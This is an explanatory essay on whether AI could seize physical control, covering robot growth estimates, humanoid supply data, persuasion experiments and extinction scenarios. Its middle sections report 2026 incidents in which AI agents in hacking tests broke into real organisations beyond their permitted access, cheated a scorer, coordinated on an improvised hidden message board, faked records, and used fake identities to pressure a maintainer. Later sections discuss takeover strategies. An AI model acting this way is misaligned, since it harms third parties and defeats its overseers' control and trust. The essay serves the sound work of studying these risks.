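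Only nine people succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers later pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and a doubling of the chance of success. The trial measured beginners' chance of success, not skilled workers' output.

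The participants also had to decide what to ask the models, and they sent about 23 prompts a day. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. An AI that watched their hands all day might have caught mistakes they didn't know they were making. The trial shows that access to a mid-2025 chatbot didn't turn most beginners into competent technicians, but it didn't test the constant direction that Davidson and Hadshar describe. AI models have also improved a great deal since then.

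### Robots that build robots

In the second phase, machines do all the physical work, including making more machines. A network of factories would make the parts for all its machines, so no single robot would need to be able to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long such a network would take to double in size.

One way is to compare what factories produce with what they own. In 2022, US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note prints billions, but the ratio is the same.) If all of that output had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in

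$$\frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 2.1\ \text{years}.$$

Davidson and Hadshar think that AI management could shorten this to a year or less.

The other way to estimate how fast the number of robots could double is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that fast would mean building new factories in weeks instead of the usual year or two. Allowing for this raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI planning lowers it to about one.

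Both calculations assume robots that can already do everything a human worker can, so they estimate only how fast growth would be after engineers have solved the hardest problem. The calculation from factory output also treats every dollar of output as if it could become a machine. But American manufacturers also make cheese and shampoo, and a cheese factory can't easily switch to making robots. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* describes a later estimate that handles this better by using input-output tables. That estimate also finds that the economy could double roughly once a year if labour were free.

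The note's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper to make. From the history of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times for each halving of their cost, and that each halving would double the growth rate. Suppose that it takes three doublings to halve the cost, and that the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each. The total time, in years, would be

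$$3\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots\right) = 6,$$

so the number of robots would become infinite within six years. Something would obviously stop this first. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that sunlight might support about 10¹⁴ robots. But when they extrapolate the fastest of their cost trends that far, the robots end up doubling in less than a second, so that trend can't continue for so long.

Biology has been used to set a more realistic limit on how fast robots and factories could multiply, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. One LessWrong reader objected that engineers might achieve faster doubling than evolution has. But fruit flies eat food that other organisms have made, whereas a self-copying industry would have to make computer chips out of rock.

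Doubling times are shortest in the third phase, because small machines can take in material faster relative to their weight. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* But those machines would probably have to be molecular, and nobody yet knows how to build a molecular factory.

### What today's robots do

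Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that rate, annual installations would take about ten years to double. Sales of professional service robots, which do jobs such as moving goods and cleaning, are growing faster, and rose 24% to almost 250,000 in 2025 (IFR 2026).

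Most industrial robots repeat a narrow set of movements, so the debate about replacing people focuses on humanoids. Their numbers are small but growing quickly:

| Period | Humanoid robots | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, for industrial and professional use | About 7,000 sold | Reuters |
| 2025, all uses | About 16,000 made | Epoch AI |
| First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 shipped | Yu |
| July to September 2026 | Over 16,000 shipped | ITHome |

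Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* explains that the 7,000 is IFR's count, which leaves out consumer and military robots. IFR's secretary general told Reuters that many of the 7,000 did no productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to collect AI training data. Carmakers had at most a few dozen in each plant. Epoch AI made the higher estimate for 2025.

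Companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026). Chinese companies made more than 97% of those robots, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), so for now the Chinese government could restrict most of the world's supply.

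The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Bank of America had forecast 90,000 for the whole year. Reaching that would take about 52,000 shipments in the last three months, more than three times the third-quarter total. Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth to theme parks, shops and reception desks, and says that factories and warehouses are still testing whether the robots are useful. The shipments therefore show that factories can build humanoids in quantity, but not that the robots could do work such as maintaining a power station.

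There is much less evidence about unfamiliar manual work. Even if a robot did each step of a twenty-step repair as reliably as Google DeepMind's system sorted parts for Mercedes-Benz (96%), it would complete the repair without a mistake only 44% of the time. Shops are a harder test than a production line because the stock keeps changing and the robots have to work around the clock. ITHome reports that the Chinese company Galbot has moved its robots in automated pharmacies from trials to daily operation, but it doesn't give their error rate or how often staff have to help.

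### Brains or hands

In their Asterisk debate, Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful but disagree about why. Cotra thinks the main weakness is the AI that controls them, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, installing a better model could immediately make existing robots much more useful. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* similarly argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot.

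Lee thinks robots' bodies aren't good enough. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard because it takes exactly the right force. The roboticist Rodney Brooks goes further, according to Clara Collier, who interviewed Lee. He argues that engineers don't even have sensors that could record what a skilled hand feels. Without those recordings, they can't train an AI to copy it, so on this view the limits of robot hands are one reason the AI that controls robots is poor.

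Robots might not need to copy human hands, however. Collier mentions the reply that self-driving cars have cameras worse than human eyes but compensate with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A robot could similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared ones. Epoch AI adds that robots from the company Physical Intelligence have done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, which suggests that good software can partly make up for limited hardware. Lee himself accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with, say, bigger knobs.

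His stronger objection is durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal small cuts. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* also lists energy use and maintenance costs among the standards humanoids must meet to compete with ordinary factory machines. Better AI could help a robot avoid falls and detect a worn motor early, but it couldn't stop the motor from wearing out.

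### Thirteen doublings

Suppose that factories build 10,000 useful humanoids this year, and that people or AIs want them to build 100 million a year. The number of doublings required is

$$\log_2\frac{10^{8}}{10^{4}} \approx 13.3.$$

This would take about 13 years at one doubling a year and under 7 years at two doublings a year. Lee similarly estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the abilities of a human worker to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. The disagreement is mostly about whether the doublings have already begun with today's humanoids or will begin only when somebody builds one that is good enough.

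War production gives some idea of how fast robot output could double. Epoch AI found that US output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year once it had mobilised. At 2.8-fold a year, robot production would reach 100 million in about nine years, though it would have to keep up that pace for longer than the war lasted. Epoch AI thinks that if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible.

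### Repairs and missing parts

The number of robots at work also depends on how long each one lasts. If factories make *P* robots a year, production grows at a rate *g* and robots last *L* years on average, the number working is roughly

$$S = \frac{P}{g + 1/L}.$$

Here *g* is 0.69 for one doubling a year and 1.39 for two. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, this gives:

| Average life | Years until 100 million are working, at one doubling a year | At two doublings a year |
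|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13.0 | 6.9 |
| 1 year | 14.0 | 7.3 |
| 1 month | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| 1 week | 19.0 | 9.5 |

Even if robots lasted only a week, the slower timeline would lengthen by just six years, because exponential growth soon makes up the losses. But keeping 100 million of them at work would mean building more than five billion a year. Nobody would pay for that, so production would stop doubling long before it reached that level. Lee's point about durability is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that the doublings would happen at all.

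Repairing a robot is cheaper than replacing it but takes labour. If each of 100 million robots needed two hours of a technician's time every week, the repairs would employ about 5 million people. If each needed two hours a year, 100,000 people would be enough. Frequent breakdowns would therefore make it much harder for an AI to do without humans, unless the robots could repair one another. In that case, two hours of repairs a week would take up only about 1% of their time, and weekly breakdowns would matter little as long as spare parts kept arriving.

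Parts could also run short. Humanoids need precise gears called reducers, which turn a motor's fast spin into enough force to lift a limb. Epoch AI estimates that the world's current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any. Making 100 million a year would take 200 times as many reducers, or 7.6 doublings. Epoch AI considers it reasonable to expect supply to double by 2028 and again by 2030. At that rate, reaching 100 million would take about 15 years, even if robot factories could double once or twice a year.

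Epoch AI thinks a rush of demand could plausibly raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030, which would be within three years if the rush began at the end of 2027. At that pace, a 200-fold increase would take five to seven years. Making reducers requires neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chipmaking, so new suppliers can enter the market more easily. But Epoch AI also thinks very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot, which would worsen the shortage. Other parts would run short after reducers. Current supplies of torque sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and servo motors for about 4.5 million, so many industries would have to grow together.

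A shortage of assembly-line workers is less likely. Epoch AI estimates that 40,000 to 120,000 people could run factories that make 10 million humanoids a year. Once robots could do those jobs, about 1% of a year's output could replace all of these workers. The mines, chip factories and parts suppliers behind the assembly line would be much harder to automate.

### What would favour each side

Researchers could test whether AI or hardware limits current humanoid robots by having a skilled person control one remotely. The person would try to repair a pump or wire a control cabinet, seeing and feeling only what the robot's sensors pick up. If people succeeded where AI failed with the same robot, that would suggest the AI is the limit and support Cotra's view. If people failed too, the hardware would be at least part of the problem, as Lee and Brooks believe.

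Another test would change only the software on the same robot. Each new model would get the same amount of time to attempt jobs in workplaces its developers had never seen, and researchers would record how often a person had to step in. A steep fall in interventions from one model to the next would support Cotra's view. She has said she would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. She would also like to know whether engineers could build a great robotic hand for $100 million. If they could, the obstacle would be cost, which usually falls as production grows.

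The most useful figures on durability would be the hours a robot works between repairs and the full cost of each hour, including technicians. Lee would treat rapid growth in the number of humanoids as evidence against his view even if the robots weren't very good, but sales to theme parks and research laboratories could mislead him. Repeat orders from factories and warehouses would be better evidence. Some of that evidence may come soon, because Counterpoint expects clearer growth in logistics and in the electronics and car supply chains in the first half of 2027.

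## What AI systems have done so far through networks and people

Robots can't yet do most physical work, so an AI that tried to gain power today would have to act mainly through computer networks and people. In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents (AIs that take many actions in a row to complete a task) had got into real computer systems, or tried to, without permission. All of these agents were taking tests of hacking ability, and none of the reports describes an AI trying to seize power. But the incidents show how far current systems can get beyond the access people give them.

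### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to an internal test called ExploitGym. In this test, agents have to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another, but they improvised a message board inside its systems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

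Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack.

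The agents first got into an application on Modal, another cloud platform, on 9 July. Two days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers, gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines, and took login credentials and a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

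The agents did all this to cheat on a test. Most already had their flags, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. This could not have helped them, because OpenAI's version of the program made no such check. An AI planning a takeover could make a similar mistake about something it could not observe, though it might still do a lot of damage before finding out.

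The incident also provides some evidence on whether copies of an AI would work together, which Karnofsky's argument assumes. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others persuaded agents near the end of their runs to get information for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks.

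The agents did not always cooperate. Some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical, a few destroyed work to stop the transfer of private data, and others hindered one another. The agents also had similar tasks and a common interest in fooling the scorer, so their teamwork doesn't show that they would agree on what to do with a country.

The agents were also poor at secrecy. Investigators could read about 1.2 million entries left on the board, and the agents often stated openly in their written reasoning that they were cheating. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained faked entries, but all the fakes they found were small trials. More careful agents would have left less evidence, and the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler fakes.

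Activity at Hugging Face fell sharply from 12 July because many of the agents' runs had ended and the others had learned little about the scorer, not because a defender stopped the attack. OpenAI's security staff first noticed something unusual on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed a break-in, and connected it to the break-in a day later.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed the service that hosted the board, and engineers rebuilt the service, incidentally erasing the messages. The agents had a new board by 8 July.

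### Three companies that Claude entered

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a Claude model broke into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

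- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning recognised that the company was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it during the hour or so before the registry's security system removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
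- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the company was real and stopped without any prompting.

The models used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, which were evidently enough to get into some ordinary companies. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

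Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43 break-ins. The rate could be much higher or lower in ordinary use, where agents have different tasks and safeguards.

### A code change that a person refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a higher rate in a much smaller test. It gave its agents live internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

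Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. Some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

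In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Another agent posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

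Security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on human vigilance. A project with a tired or trusting maintainer might have accepted the code.

A second independent tester reported similar behaviour by OpenAI and Anthropic models the same day AISI did, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

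### Attacks on simulated industrial controls

A break-in matters more for physical control if it reaches the computers that run pumps, valves and other equipment. AISI has tested AI agents on simulated networks called cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

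At first, no model could finish the industrial range. AISI reported that GPT-5.5 and an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview both failed, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Both got stuck on the ordinary computer systems that an attacker has to pass through before reaching the controls, so the tests revealed little about how well they could attack the controls themselves.

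A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The networks were small and had no defenders, and the model started with access to them. A real plant might have the same weaknesses, but its staff could notice the attack and switch equipment to manual control.

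Completing such an attack would support the damage claim more than the takeover claim. An agent that can open a valve might flood a building, but keeping a plant running for a year would require much more, including people to replace valves. The U.S. Department of Energy has designed a system called Stormbreaker to test AI agents in power-system and industrial settings. These tests could show how reliably agents can operate such equipment, as well as attack it.

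AI models' hacking ability is improving quickly. AISI tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take an expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend. Both completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the test can no longer measure their limits well.

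The security firm Irregular, which ran the environments in which Claude reached the real companies, also tests models on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tests are better evidence of what would work outside a simulation, but they still don't include a security team trying to stop the agent.

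### Money and hired help

AI systems have done much less with money than with networks. During the run in which it got into a security company's systems, Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its malicious package. The account required an email address, which required a phone number. Anthropic says the model tried several ways to obtain funds for the number, and all of them failed. It eventually found an email provider that didn't require one.

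Deliberate trials of AI-run businesses have also had modest results. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, while staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. It lost money, partly because it sold goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. Current models are much more capable, so this is weak evidence about what they could earn.

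Getting one person to do one small job is easier. In a test before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, researchers helped the model contact a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved a puzzle designed to keep out bots. But an AI running a power station would need many people to keep coming to work, even if they found out that their employer was an AI.

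### How well AI persuades people

An AI could get more help from people if it were unusually persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion, with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

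The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points, compared with the control group) | AI's lead over them (points) |
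|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and could see what it would have written in their place. Their row uses the AI's score in that experiment alone. Measured the same way, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points, so coaching may have helped a little.

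The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Even at human speed, an AI could hold thousands of such conversations at once.

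The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants talked to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to the canvassers gave 7 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the AI's effect shrank at a steady rate, it halved about every three and a half months. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. To keep political support, an AI would therefore have to keep talking to people, but it might need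 only a few minutes to get somebody to do a single job.

The participants had volunteered for a paid survey and risked at most a pound they had just received. The maintainer in AISI's test had a reason to be suspicious and a project to protect, and several fake identities didn't change his mind. One refusal can't show how most people would respond, but it suggests that results from willing strangers may overstate how easily an AI could persuade someone whose job is to check things.

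### What the missing safeguards change

All three sets of incidents came from tests in which some of the models' usual protections were off. Testers turn protections off to learn what a model can do before criminals or careless users find out.

| | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Left open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
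| Missing protections | Product safeguards and monitoring of the models' reasoning | Misuse filters and live monitoring | Misuse filters and live monitoring |
| Time from first intrusion to discovery | 10 days | About 3 months | 3 days |

These protections might have made a large difference. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both companies were judging their own products, and the outside investigation at OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards worked.

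But only the protections on the attacking agents were off. Hugging Face and the other companies had their normal defences, and the agents got through them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capability becomes power only when people grant it, but these agents used their capability to gain access outside the tests that nobody had granted them. This counts against a sharp distinction between capability and power, at least on computer networks.

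The evidence suggests that tighter permissions and live monitoring, which Narayanan and Kapoor already recommend, would have prevented most of this, but leading AI companies didn't apply those controls to some of their most capable models. Some users won't apply them at all. AISI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, are only four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking.

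The amount of human help the models need is also changing. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (May 2026), Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW called a model "a brain without a body" and said it worked best with a skilled human. Two months later, hundreds of agents sustained an attack for several days without any human directing them, though nothing they did moved any physical equipment.

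### The pauses that followed

People kept control of the machines throughout. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of its security alert. It then quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of the research model behind most of the attack, and told the outside investigators that even its own researchers could no longer use the model. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI said separately that it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

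Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem. It also paused some training, according to *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database. AISI cut off its staff's access to the most capable models.

These pauses worked because the companies owned the hardware and the agents had nowhere else to run. Anthropic found no case in which Claude had copied itself out of the test. OpenAI's account lists stolen credentials and data but mentions no stolen weights. The most worrying detail is the agents' administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, because an AI would need similar access to hide its own work inside a company's data centre, as in Karnofsky's scenario.

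Pausing may become harder. OpenAI says its pause was expensive and delayed its research, and a company that stops alone gives its competitors time to catch up. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people download it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post from Cotra's newsletter, calls the incident a major warning shot in its subtitle and says it "might be the last one we get".

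People also relied on AI to find out what had happened. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. If investigators come to depend on AI for this work, they could be able to shut a system down but not know when they need to.

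### Signs of lasting physical control

None of these incidents shows an AI keeping control of anything after people found out and tried to take it back. Evidence of lasting physical control would have to include most of the following:

- An agent keeps running for weeks on machines whose owners are trying to remove it.
- It pays for electricity, equipment and labour with money it has earned or stolen.
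- People do physical work for it and continue after their employer or the police tell them to stop.
- The equipment it controls keeps working through breakdowns and shortages of parts.

A brief blackout caused by an AI would be alarming but would meet none of these conditions. An agent that quietly ran a warehouse for a year with the owner's permission would meet the last one, and perhaps part of the second. It would show that an AI could do useful physical work, but no one would have tested whether people could take the warehouse back.

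Researchers could test that directly with an eviction exercise. An agent would get a month to establish itself in a copy of a company's network, with a budget and a few paid helpers. Defenders would then try to remove it and record how long that took. AISI already plans to add active defences to its cyber ranges. For industrial systems, the agent would have to keep a simulated plant at a set output while operators tried to regain control. If newer models held on longer against the same defenders, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The exercise would have to let the operators cut the power and turn valves by hand, as they could in a real plant.

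## How much control a catastrophe would require

An AI could do enormous harm without keeping control of anything for long. Killing everyone, or ruling them permanently, would require much more control. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research institute, tried to work out what an AI would need to cause human extinction.

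### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. A single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, so the researchers tried to build one. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

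They examined three threats that many people consider existential:

| Threat | Could it cause extinction? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | People are too dispersed, and there are too few warheads to ruin all the world's farmland |
| Pathogens | Possibly | Something would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves |
| Climate change | Not through ordinary warming, but possibly through deliberate, extreme warming | People could move towards the poles, but a large enough industrial effort might leave them nowhere to go |

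The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (The Sociable, 2025) reports that the researchers called it a potential falsification but said it was unclear how AI would help cause it. They could not determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk or rule it out.

Their arithmetic shows why extinction is so much harder than mass death. If a disease killed 99.99% of a world population of 8.2 billion, the number of survivors would be

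$$8.2\times10^{9}\times(1-0.9999) = 820{,}000.$$

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the human species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million.

Those 820,000 survivors would be much worse off than the population of an ordinary city. If they were spread evenly, a city of a million would have 100 survivors, with no working hospital or power station. The RAND team accepts that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. But the deaths would probably be uneven, because a remote island that closed its harbour in time might lose nobody. The chance of extinction therefore depends less on how deadly a disease is than on whether anything lethal reaches every community.

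The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. The aim of causing it.
2. Control over the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to win people's help, by persuasion or deception, and to stay hidden for long enough.
4. The ability to carry on without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

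The researchers think an AI's attempt would fail if it lacked any of these. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He has since become blunter about forecasts of extinction, calling them "prophecies" in the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) because they all rest on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to everyone's death.

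### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats to humanity's survival, objected in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three threats. This is the argument that people cannot list everything a superintelligence might do, and a familiar problem with it is that it could be made against any list.

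The group's other objection is that conquerors rarely win by killing everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 7,800 of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the country then surrendered. An AI could likewise take control by showing its strength, then cause extinction later by any means and over any length of time.

An AI that attacked a free population would need to meet all four of RAND's requirements at once, but after a takeover it could meet them one by one. It would already control the physical systems and have much less to hide, and it could order people to build the machines that would replace them. It might not even need to aim for extinction. If it kept covering farmland with solar panels and factories, people could starve as a side effect and would have no way to stop it.

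But the reply shifts most of the difficulty to the takeover, which it supports with an analogy instead of a scenario. One reader complained that it needed a concrete example. The Dutch surrendered because German troops were already in the country and German aircraft could plainly destroy another city. An AI without an army would have to threaten every government just as credibly, including those with nuclear weapons. The Netherlands also regained its independence in 1945 because armies outside it were still fighting. A worldwide takeover would leave nobody outside to help, but it would be much harder to achieve because it would have to include every country.

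In the discussion below the post, one defender of the reply argued that whoever controls a population can, by definition, do anything they want with it, but real control is rarely that complete. People obey threats because obeying seems safer than refusing, and they lose that reason when an order would plainly lead to everyone's death. An AI that still needed human workers would have to hide what their work would lead to, so it couldn't give up secrecy completely.

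### Ruling people one depends on

AI Impacts argued that an AI would have a strong reason to keep people alive while it needed them. That gives people some protection from extinction but little protection from being ruled by the AI. Kings have depended on farmers for food and soldiers for protection, yet most farmers and soldiers have had little say in government.

An AI's dependence on human workers gives them power only if enough of them refuse to work together. Suppose an AI has taken control of a region and needs 80 of the 100 technicians at its power station. If ten refuse to work, it can have them punished and keep the station running. To shut the station down, at least 21 have to refuse, and each must risk punishment before knowing whether the others will join. An AI that read everyone's messages could make this very difficult to organise.

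The German occupation of the Netherlands shows how a ruler can respond even when many workers refuse to cooperate. In September 1944, Dutch railway workers went on strike to help the advancing Allies. The Germans brought in their own crews to run military trains and stopped food shipments to the western cities for several weeks, which contributed to a famine that winter. The Germans needed the railways, but they had some replacement workers, and the Dutch needed the railways even more.

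Workers' power over an AI would depend on how soon their absence would hurt it and how easily it could replace them. A strike by electricity workers would hurt the AI quickly, but if chip engineers went on strike, it would have years to train replacements or wait for the strikers to give in.

An AI without robots would also need people to enforce its orders. Human dictators have the same problem, and some have fallen when their guards changed sides. An AI's rule could be more stable than a dictator's because the AI might watch everyone and never grow old, but it would still need its guards to keep obeying and its hardware to keep working.

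### What the conquistadors relied on

The Spanish conquests in America are a more extreme case of a few outsiders gaining control of people they depended on. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses them to challenge the idea that a group must be stronger than everyone else combined before it can take over. He warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

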